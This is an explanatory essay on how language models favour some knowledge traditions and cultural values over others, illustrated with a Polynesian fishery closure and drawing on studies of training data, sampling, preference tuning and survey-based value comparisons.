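# Whose Knowledge Language Models Treat as Legitimate: Cultural Skew in Answers on Ecology, Policy and Government

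## What does it mean for a language model to legitimise knowledge?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer users' questions. People ask such programs how to restore a wetland, cut a country's emissions or run a ministry. Several knowledge traditions can address most of these questions. A knowledge tradition is a body of concepts, methods and accepted claims that a community maintains, such as development economics or a people's customary management of its land. An answer of a few hundred words cannot start from all of them. Legitimation means treating one claim or tradition as the normal, credible place to start. Marginalisation means leaving a tradition out, reducing it to a caveat, or describing it only in another tradition's terms.

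Neither word implies anything about who is right. Any sensible answer about cholera legitimises germ theory, and few people would object. Deciding when an uneven answer is a fault is a separate and harder question.

### From text to answer

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the program processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts each next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) well from the words before it. In *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman gives the example that "road" is likelier than "sofa" after "the car drove down the". The model learns that cars drive on roads from the pattern of words, without a programmer entering that fact, and it also picks up whatever slant the text has.

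In the next stage, preference tuning, human raters or a program standing in for them compare candidate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Much of a chatbot's helpful, even tone comes from this stage, as do some of its tendencies in what it includes in an answer.

A language model can be given documents fetched at the time of the question, which is called retrieval. Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024), in *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*, describe a chatbot they built in 2023 to answer questions about the High Seas Treaty, the United Nations agreement on marine life outside national waters. Their program searched a database of treaty documents for the passages closest to the user's question and passed them to ChatGPT, which composed the reply. Even with these passages, the answers were slanted.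 On how countries would share the benefits of marine genetic resources, they were consistently positive about the treaty's achievements in equity and largely left out the trouble that poorer countries would have in making the mechanism work. The team read sample conversations closely but did not count how often this happened, so the study shows that a slant can remain despite retrieval, but not how common it is.

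A search engine would answer the same question with a list of sources. The reader sees that a ministry, a university and a campaign group disagree, and chooses between them. The ranking also favours some publishers, but the others stay on the page. With a chatbot, most of that choice is made before the reader sees the answer, which is a single text in one voice. Many chatbots now attach links, which narrows the difference, but readers have to follow them to find the disagreement.

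Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) argue in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* that people credit generated text with unearned objectivity and authority, and may come to trust it over the experience of the people it describes. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure readers' trust. Zuckerman describes a colleague from Kashmir who found that ChatGPT did well when asked to begin a story set in London or Paris. For Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplied generic "developing world" details that would fool an American but not a Kashmiri. Readers can see that information is missing when a search returns no good results, but fluent prose hides the gap.

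### One village, three answers

Imagine a coastal village that asks a model how to revive its depleted fishery. The model might give any of three answers.

- **State quotas.** Government scientists estimate how many fish remain and how fast they breed (a stock assessment), and a ministry sets and enforces a yearly limit on the catch.
- **Tradable catch shares.** There is still a limit on the total catch, but fishers own portions of it, which they can sell. Economists who favour this expect owners to look after a stock in which they hold a stake.
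- **A customary closure.** The community closes part of the lagoon for a time, on its own authority, and reopens it when it judges that the fish have recovered. The Polynesian *rāhui* is a closure of this kind.

The word rāhui covers both a temporary ban on harvesting and a wedge of territory running from mountain ridge to reef, according to *Crafting the success and failure of decentralized marine management* (Wencélius, Lauer and Bambridge, 2022). In Tahiti before European contact, nobles imposed the ban, often to build up stocks for a ceremony, and a spiritual prohibition (*tapu*) backed it. The village committee that decides on a closure is a modern form. The revival of rāhui began on the island of Rapa in the 1980s, after freezers let fishers store their catch for sale elsewhere and overfishing followed, according to *In French Polynesia, an Ancient Conservation Model Is Helping Revive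 Fisheries* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2022). In recent rāhui, the community manages the closure and government regulations protect it.

Now suppose that the village asks the model its question a hundred times, and that sixty answers centre on quotas, thirty-five on catch shares and five on a rāhui. Skew is a systematic difference between what a model's answers contain and a stated baseline, so the same answers can be skewed relative to one baseline and not another. This split might roughly match textbooks of fisheries economics, but it would not match practice in the South Pacific. *Linking small-scale fisheries co-management to U.N. Sustainable Development Goals* reports that periodic closures are the main component of many shared-management schemes there.

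Skew can also affect different parts of an answer. Skew in knowledge concerns which claims and sources appear. The hundred answers might all draw on stock-assessment manuals and never on what older fishers know about spawning seasons.

Skew in values affects which outcomes a model's answers favour, and it can persist even when the facts are correct. Two answers could draw on the same studies, but one could rank the options by the value of the total catch and the other by whether every household can still fish for food. The choice matters in places like Moorea, an island near Tahiti, where Wencélius and colleagues found that more than half of households do some reef fishing but only a few fishers make their whole living from it.

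Framing is the choice of what counts as the problem, what caused it, who is responsible and which remedies deserve consideration. In all three answers to the village, including the rāhui, the problem is too much fishing. Many fishers on Moorea disagreed. They complained that the island's protected areas were conveniently close to resorts, and that officials enforced the rules against fishers while tour operators broke them freely. If the problem is that hotels are taking over the lagoon, even well-sourced answers about catch limits miss it. This makes framing skew hard to catch, and it is harder still because the user's own question ("how do we revive a depleted fishery?") often already includes part of the framing.

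### Omission, caveat and translation

Take the rāhui again. Omission is the plain case: the answer covers quotas and catch shares, and stops.

Reducing knowledge to a caveat is more common in polite prose. A model may write five paragraphs on stock assessment, then close with a line about consulting local communities and respecting traditional practices. Such an answer treats the rāhui as a courtesy rather than a way of managing fish.

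Translating a practice into another tradition's terms can look like including it. The answer recommends a "temporary no-take zone with community buy-in", which sounds like a rāhui but leaves out most of what makes it one: the authority to declare it, the tapu behind it, and the land above the lagoon. Something similar happened on Moorea without a language model. The island's 2004 marine plan set up eight permanent protected areas. Fishers who acknowledged being consulted said the planners had promised rāhui, which are temporary closures. The plan's staff deny this. Wencélius and colleagues doubt that a translation error between French and Tahitian explains the dispute. They interpret the fishers as wanting a different kind of management, with less control by outside experts.

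Some caveats are correct, though, and a model is right to include them. *Linking small-scale fisheries co-management to U.N. Sustainable Development Goals* reports that periodic closures often improve stocks in the short term, but that badly timed openings and closures can deplete a species over several cycles. The suspicion of marginalisation arises when a model mentions the weaknesses of the rāhui but not those of the quota.

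### Cultural erasure in two Google models

Two of these patterns closely resemble the kinds of erasure studied in an experiment, *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), by Rida Qadri, Aida Davani and colleagues at Google. They borrow the term from media studies, where it describes how newspapers and television ignore or caricature communities. They distinguish erasure by omission, in which a culture does not appear, from erasure by simplification, in which it appears in only one dimension.

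To look for simplification, the team had PaLM, a 2022 Google model, describe 50 cities. Five prompts, each sampled ten times per city, gave 2,500 descriptions, and three raters marked each one for themes such as culture, economy and history. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions most often featured culture were Western, while nine of the ten that scored lowest on culture were in Africa or Asia. The economic theme showed the reverse pattern, with seven of its top ten cities in Africa or Asia. Raters found the two themes about equally often in descriptions of African cities, culture in about 21% and economy in about 20%, so the contrast is with other continents. The 21% looks very low given that one of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture.

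To test for omission, they asked PaLM 2, the successor model, for travel advice, using the prompt "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and six variants, and collected 280 responses. Cities in Southern Europe came up in 49% of responses and cities in Western Europe in 41%. Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never came up, including Polynesia, the Caribbean, and Western, Eastern and Central Africa. The range was also narrow within the favoured regions, since London was the only Northern European city mentioned.

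Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one commercial service, and that crowd raters, who in their study worked in India, may lack the knowledge to judge places across the world. Google has since replaced both systems. The travel test also lacks a baseline, because nobody has established how often a good adviser would recommend Polynesia to someone who loves museums. The result of zero in 280 is striking, but it is easier to call it an omission than an error. Describing a city is also quite different from explaining how to manage a lagoon, so the study bears on knowledge traditions only by analogy. A model that describes a region mainly through its economy may also be less likely to treat the region's people as a source of expertise.

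### Thinkable futures

A travel recommendation offers the person who asked a small set of possible futures, and an answer about policy offers larger ones. "Thinkable futures" are the options that an answer presents as realistic. If the village reads that "some advocate a return to customary control of the lagoon, although this is rarely practical today", customary control is not a thinkable future, even though the answer mentions it.

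A related, older idea appears in the work of Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist whose prison notebooks Zuckerman applies to language models. Gramsci argued that unequal societies last partly because schools, newspapers and churches make the existing order look like common sense. Zuckerman worries that models now carry the common sense of the people who wrote most of the web. Experiments would be needed to show whether this narrows what readers themselves think is possible.

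### Who is wronged?

Many critics of skewed answers use the term epistemic injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker coined for a wrong done to people as knowers. She described two forms, both with stricter conditions than their popular use suggests.

*Testimonial Injustice* (2007), the first chapter of Fricker's book on the subject, defines the central case of this injustice as an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit", in which a hearer gives a speaker less credence than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity. Her example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, against plain evidence because the jurors cannot bring themselves to believe him. An innocent error is not a testimonial injustice, as when a philosopher discounts a colleague's views on ethics because a website mistakenly listed him among the medics. Giving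 someone too much credibility usually does not count either. Referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a research method do commit testimonial injustice, but Fricker calls it incidental because the prejudice does not affect other parts of its victims' lives.

In *Think Interview* (2023), a conversation with the philosopher Stephen Law, Fricker describes hermeneutical injustice as a wrongful "deficit of intelligibility". People cannot make an experience understood, to others or even to themselves, because their group has had too little part in building the shared stock of concepts, which lacks the ones they need. Her best-known example, as *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization* recounts, is Carmita Wood, who could not make her experience of sexual harassment intelligible to an official at the Department of Labor. Rebecca Mason objected in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that marginalised groups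 often understand their own experience well, and that the gap lies in the dominant group's concepts. Fricker's account in the interview also covers that case, which is the one that fits the rāhui, because the reader of "temporary no-take zone" lacks a concept that the villagers have.

Neither idea applies to a language model without some adjustment. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) finds testimonial injustice wherever models downrank, mistranslate or fail to recognise contributions in non-dominant languages. Fricker's definition, however, requires a prejudiced hearer, and it is not obvious that a model is one. Kay and colleagues instead place the fault with the user, who gives the algorithm too much credibility. Fricker had set aside cases of excess credibility, but both accounts apply if trust in the algorithm leads someone to disbelieve a villager.

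An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, which Fricker discusses in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), fits more closely. A court keeps calling the same white men as expert witnesses because nobody has updated its list for years, so other qualified people never get the chance to speak. No one intends to exclude them, and no one disbelieves them, but Fricker still counts this as testimonial injustice, of a "pre-emptive" and structural kind. Training text with many stock assessments and almost nothing by the people who run a rāhui would work much like that list.

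Even so, Fricker warns against extending the category to every rigged system for sharing knowledge. She allows for a separate, distributive kind of epistemic injustice, in which people get less than their fair share of education, information or expert advice. A village that gets a thin answer about its own lagoon might have this kind of complaint, even if no one has dismissed its testimony.

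## Why do models favour some bodies of knowledge?

A model's answer to the coastal village might leave out the rāhui because people decades ago never wrote the practice down, or because software discarded an unlikely word while generating the answer. Researchers have tested some of the possible causes by experiment and only inferred others.

### What people write down and what developers collect

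Language models learn from text, so knowledge that people pass on by speech or example reaches them only after someone, often an outsider, has written it down. For example, priests in Rajasthan sing the Pabuji epic beside a painted scroll. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared stories by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with the epic, but even this study used 11 passages from an English translation, which leave out the singing and the scroll.

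Models retain written knowledge better when it is common. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research on why. A fact that appears rarely in training adjusts the model only a few times, and later training on more common material can overwrite those adjustments. Studies in the review found that a model's ability to answer a question depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. This is good evidence about single facts, but extending it to whole traditions is an inference, though a reasonable one.

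Much more text is available in some languages than in others. In mC4, a public collection of web text sorted by language, the English part has 3.1 billion lines and the Arabic part has 0.96 billion. Nepali and Telugu have much less text than Arabic. Even the text in Arabic may not be about Arab life.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, built a test called CAMeL from real Arabic tweets, each with a word or name removed. In 250 of them, the remaining text clearly concerns Arab life, as when someone boasts of their Arab cooking just before naming the dish. For each gap, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to an Arab dish, name or city and to a Western one. The Western word should almost never have been rated more probable, but it was roughly 40 to 60% of the time, even in models trained only on Arabic.

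To look for the source of the Western skew, Naous and colleagues fitted a very simple model to each of six collections of Arabic text. Each model predicted every word from the three before it, so its predictions reflected little except word counts in its collection. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-skewed, followed by international news and general web text. Local news and tweets were the least skewed. The researchers attribute the Wikipedia result to the many Arabic articles on Western subjects, and suspect that much of the web text was machine-translated from languages such as English.

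The Wikipedia result matters because developers often treat Wikipedia as some of the best training text. A quality filter that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia would skew the rest of a corpus the same way. Both this and the idea that a skewed corpus produces a skewed chatbot are inferences, because the team did not train large models on different mixtures of the six sources and compare them. Tweets may also have had an advantage, since the test sentences came from Twitter.

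Word frequency only partly explains the skew. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, ran matching tests in Arabic and English. In Arabic passages, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, identified 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. In English the gap shrank to about one percentage point. The models they tested did poorly on very rare Arab names, but also on some that occur more than a million times. Many of those double as ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube, for instance, also means "flipped". Among very frequent place names, models did worse on the ones with a second meaning. So some of the apparent preference for the West comes from difficulty with Arabic, and adding more Arabic text alone might not fix it.

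### How sampling thins out a minority view

Suppose a model exactly reproduces the balance of views in its training texts, and that 95% of the relevant texts favour catch limits and 5% favour a customary closure. When the model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If nothing adjusts these probabilities, the closure would appear in about 50 of every 1,000 answers.

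Developers usually adjust the draw with settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.95 becomes 0.9025 and 0.05 becomes 0.0025. After rescaling, the probability of the closure has fallen from 5% to 0.28%, or about 3 answers in 1,000.

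Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely options. With a threshold of 90%, the software keeps the fewest options whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Catch limits alone reach 90%, so the closure never appears.

The example simplifies a good deal, because a model chooses fragments of words, not whole views. An answer could bring in the rāhui through many sentences, and a cut-off that excludes one may allow another. But an opening such as "Start with a stock assessment" can determine which view the answer takes before the model writes anything about who owns the lagoon. The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how much the cut-off contributes to the skew of any particular chatbot. Badhe and colleagues list this kind of cut-off among the ways models lose rare knowledge that training had preserved.

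Sampling more heavily from a model's likely continuations is reasonable, because the unlikely ones include a lot of nonsense. However, neither sampling setting can separate minority views from mistakes.

### Learning from examples and from ratings

Before preference tuning, developers usually train the model to imitate a large set of example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then shifts probability towards answers that score well with raters. In the standard version, the ideal result follows a short formula:

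new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reward is a score that predicts how much raters will like an answer. β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour, so a small β gives the raters more influence.

If raters prefer the majority view by a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, that view's relative weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. Its 95 parts become 702 while the closure, the minority view, stays at 5, so the closure's share falls from 5% to about 0.7%. If the developer also samples at temperature 0.5, the closure appears about once in 20,000 answers.

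Tuning a model on human ratings can make it favour some bodies of knowledge even if the raters are not prejudiced. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a case with two competing answers, in which tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by a term for the raters' preference. If that term is 5% for one answer, and the untuned model also gave it 5%, the tuned model gives it about 0.3%, rather than the 5% that would match the raters' preferences. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the raters prefer. The paper calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

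There is also some evidence that raters prefer typical answers. Research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that people comparing answers tend to favour the one to which the untuned model already gave a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Raters are also limited to the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaned overwhelmingly towards "self-expression" values, which stress personal choice over security, so raters who wanted something else had little to choose from.

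### Does tuning narrow the answers?

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared ten open models in five pairs, each with one model that had gone through preference tuning and one that had not. Each model was small, with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

In one task, each model named the colour it associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The team simulated 150 people per model by varying the prompt or the temperature, and asked each simulated person twice. Real people's answers differ more from other people's than from their own earlier answers, which suggests that they hold different concepts. The team measured diversity as the gap between these two kinds of variation. The gap averaged 15.82 for humans and was far smaller for every model. Preference tuning reduced it further, by about 0.5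 on average.

The other task used comparisons, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Preference tuning lowered the probability for models by about 0.08. A few untuned models reached the human level.

The effect is statistically clear but modest, and the main finding may be that all the models' answers were far less diverse than people's. Raising the temperature did little to restore diversity. The comparison is also imperfect. Two models gave too many invalid replies to be included in the colour task, which left three complete pairs, and the models in a pair sometimes differed in more than preference tuning. Choosing a colour for "obligation" is also very different from answering a question about fisheries policy,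 so the result may not carry over.

More recently, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of models through each stage of training. Olmo 3's developers publish the intermediate versions and the training data. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the untuned model's diversity.

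| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Preference tuning | Rewards for checkable answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The largest losses of diversity came from training the models to imitate example answers, before any rater had compared two answers. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity. Think probably lost more than Instruct because its examples came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. But the developers built Instruct on top of an early version of Think, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the examples.

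Some of the narrowing is welcome, since more than 90% of the diversity lost on one set of programming problems consisted of wrong answers. Answers about who should control a lagoon cannot be checked in the same way. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that the measure cannot show which perspectives disappeared.

*Value Drifts* (2025) also found, in controlled experiments that varied training data and methods separately on Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models, that supervised fine-tuning on example responses generally set a model's values and preference tuning rarely changed them. Different tuning methods still produced different values when the preference data was held fixed. Imitating examples does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the target text, and that fine-tuning can bring a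 model closer to the target whether it starts out more or less varied. The worked example above is therefore a possible outcome of preference tuning, but may not be the usual one.

Unlike these experiments, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) shows whose knowledge is favoured when answers change. It tests 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number. The researchers asked the questions in 12 languages without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of replies gave the American answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some countries share an answer with the United States. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date for the American constitution.

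In a comparison of open models before and after tuning, the tuned versions gave the American answer more often. They also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Untuned models tend to name one country, while tuned models tend to name several, usually including the United States. Tuning also tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language, such as Spain and Honduras, so it can make answers both more inclusive and more American.

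### Written rules and hedging

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave, such as being balanced on contested questions or deferring to expert consensus. These rules can shape the example answers, or the instructions for an AI judge that scores candidate answers in place of people. In four of the five pairs that Murthy and colleagues tested, the preferences came from AI. A judge told to reward expert consensus might take "expert" to mean a published scientist, and mark down an answer that begins with the village committee. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require two copies of a model whose training differed in a single rule.

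Rules and ratings that reward balance may also explain a kind of hedging in which the model mentions a criticism without changing its advice. The model tells the village that catch limits can override customary rights, then recommends catch limits, a timetable and a patrol boat without taking those rights into account. A reader can test whether the criticism affected the advice by deleting it and checking whether any recommendation would have to change.

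Training may teach models to add a sentence of criticism rather than rework the whole plan around customary rights, because the sentence makes an answer look balanced with little risk of error, while reworking the plan gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but again it is inferred. Badhe and colleagues describe a related effect, in which preference tuning encourages models to hedge or decline on obscure topics because raters penalise errors.

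### Missing knowledge and unprompted knowledge

A model that never mentions the rāhui unprompted may have learned nothing about it, or may be able to describe the practice well when asked. Ordinary answers don't show which is true.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan.

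One study tested seven models from 2024 on questions with two possible answers, using Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Asking in English with a line such as "I live in Turkey" usually produced the local answer more often than asking in Turkish without it, typically by more than 10 percentage points. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in a small model called Aya. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, removed most of the gap. The researchers could also produce local answers with no cue in the prompt by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was already in the model. However, naming the country made the stories that models wrote more alike and more stereotyped.

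Stories about India show a similar pattern. In TALES, a project Rathore describes, 108 expert annotators found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of stories written by language models. Much of the problem lay in using knowledge the models already had, since they correctly answered about 77% of direct factual questions on the same material in English.

A model's weak command of a language can also hide what it knows. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages other than English. They asked general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in the local language. The general questions show how much worse a model performs because it is working in the local language. For Nepali and Telugu, this penalty averaged 1.22 on the study's scale of ability, compared with only 0.27 on the cultural questions. The difference,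 0.95, is the advantage the local language gives in reaching local knowledge, after accounting for weaker language skills.

The advantage appeared in 98% of model-language combinations. The four commercial models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language even without the correction. But Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, which removed many of the models most likely to lack the knowledge. Their questions were also multiple-choice, and recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it.

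Rathore found the opposite for storytelling, where prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced stories less similar to the reference texts than English prompts did. But the reference texts were in English, and the software that judged similarity was trained mostly on English, so part of the difference may come from how similarity was measured.

Someone who wanted to know which problem the village faces could run a series of tests.

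1. **Ask the plain question** a hundred times and count how often the rāhui comes up. This gives the unprompted rate.
2. **Add the place but not the practice**, for instance "we live on Moorea". If the rāhui now appears regularly, the model had the knowledge and lacked only a cue.
3. **Name the practice and ask for details** that a guess would not supply, such as who may declare a closure. People who run a rāhui should mark the answers. Good answers here, after a low unprompted rate, mean that the knowledge is present but not offered.
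4. **Repeat the detailed questions in French and Tahitian**, alongside general questions in both languages. If the general answers are also poor, the language is at least part of the problem.
5. **Supply a good written account and ask again.** A model that fails without the account in every language, and succeeds with it, probably lacks the knowledge.

Even when a model has learned the facts about a place, naming the place in a question does not always produce the right answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. A model could also pass every test on the rāhui using published anthropology, without any knowledge from the fishers who decide when the lagoon should open.

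## Whose values do models' survey answers resemble?

Grading a model's answers about the rāhui requires people who run one. Values are easier to check, because pollsters have asked people around the world the same multiple-choice questions for decades. The World Values Survey, an academic project, covers about 120 countries and territories, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs similar surveys. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and see which country's answers are most like the model's.

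Researchers record the model's answers in one of three ways. They can have the model pick an option, as a person would, read off the probability it assigns to each option, or ask it to estimate what percentage of some population would choose each one. A model could estimate Jordanians' answers accurately and still answer like a Finn when the prompt doesn't mention Jordan.

### Five GPT models on a map of values

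In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models on a map that social scientists use to compare countries. The final version, from September 2024, covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel created the map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and political participation. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience to authority, to secular ones.

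Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position on the map. People rate how happy they are, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and how far they find homosexuality and abortion justifiable. They say whether they trust most people, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether they have signed a petition. They also pick the most important national goals from a list of four, and the qualities children should learn at home. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then reduces the ten answers to two numbers. Those two numbers account for 39% of the variation among respondents, so the map leaves out more than half of that variation, even for people.

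Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", and averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction (GPT-3 got only one). They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model, at (x₁, y₁), and each of 107 countries, at (x₂, y₂):

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Afterwards they repeated the questions with a country in the instruction, as in "an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand".

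| Model | Nearest countries | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, Norway, Denmark | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, Switzerland, Iceland | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

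Jordan was the farthest country from all four of these models, at more than 4 units. Naming the country reduced GPT-3's average distance only from 2.39 to 2.11. A model that followed the first instruction literally would answer as the average human, near the middle of the map, but GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's.

Asking GPT-4o to answer as someone from a named country worked very well for Jordan, where its distance from the country shrank from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 when it answered as an average human to 2.43 when it answered as a Finn, and its distance from Switzerland grew about as much. With the country named, the average distance was still 1.57, roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

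### Scoring a whole spread of answers

A single point on a map hides disagreement within a country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, kept the disagreement in. They gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. For every question, they compared those probabilities with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each option. The similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. *CultureBank* (2024), a later project that reused the questions, gives the distance as:

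distance = √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

Here P is the distribution of the population's answers, Q is the distribution of the model's, and M is the average of the two. D(P‖M) measures how far P departs from M. It is the sum, over all answer options, of the option's share in P times the logarithm of the ratio of its share in P to its share in M.

Suppose that 60% of a population agree with a policy, 30% disagree and 10% are unsure, while the model's probabilities are 90%, 10% and 0%.

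1. The midpoint is 75%, 20% and 5%.
2. For the population, 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05) comes to 0.082.
3. For the model, 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) comes to 0.137. The option with zero probability adds nothing.
4. The average of the two is 0.110 and its square root is 0.33, so the similarity is 0.67.

With base-2 logarithms, identical answers score 1 and answers with no option in common score 0. With natural logarithms, the 0.67 would be 0.72, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The score also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country picks "agree strongly", a model scores 0 whether it always picks "agree" or always picks "disagree strongly".

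The answers of Anthropic's model most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America, but even there they could differ considerably. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers became more similar to that country's overall, but some were caricatures. About 31% of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, but the model gave that option a 74% probability when answering as a Russian. When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers still didn't most closely match those of people who speak these languages.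 In Turkish, for instance, the model defended the right to call publicly for violent protest, whereas 57% of respondents in Turkey thought the government should be able to prevent such calls.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved on from all of these models. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Qwen3.6-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, alongside three American models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked for estimates of how a population would answer, and compared them with surveys from 40 countries. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates lay on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24. (The scale differs from the one in the GPT study. Here the average country lies 0.40 units from the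 centre of the map.)

The default population no longer looked northern European. Claude's and GPT-5.5's default populations were closest to the models' own estimates for Argentina and Uruguay, Gemini's to its estimates for Uruguay and the United States, and Qwen's to its estimates for Taiwan and Singapore. The 40 countries included the Netherlands and Australia, which were close to the earlier GPT models, but neither was among any model's five closest. This change may be due as much to the new question as to the new models, since asking about "a population of adults" invites a guess somewhere in the middle.

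Even with the country named, three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, and Qwen did so most. The estimates were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also near the bottom. The estimates were also out of date, since the survey that best matched a model's estimate was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one.

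An earlier test, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), found that models placed different countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Daryani and colleagues found some of this clustering in Claude and Qwen, but the differences between countries in the models' answers were mostly as large as those in the surveys.

Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models answer surveys like people in China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with survey respondents from both countries, in English and Chinese, and reports that American values persist in the Chinese models. By contrast, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models' answers prioritised individualistic values such as autonomy, while Chinese models' answers favoured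 harmony.

A developer's nationality seems a poor guide to a model's answers. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that models reflect their creators' values, but its own scores do not divide neatly by country. On acceptance of unequal power, in English, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek scored −0.07 and −0.22, with the American model GPT between them at −0.10. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), DeepSeek predicted Americans' views on abortion better than any other model tested, with an accuracy of 0.53 against at most 0.46. On Chinese respondents' views of capitalism, its accuracy was only 0.36, against 0.54 for Qwen.

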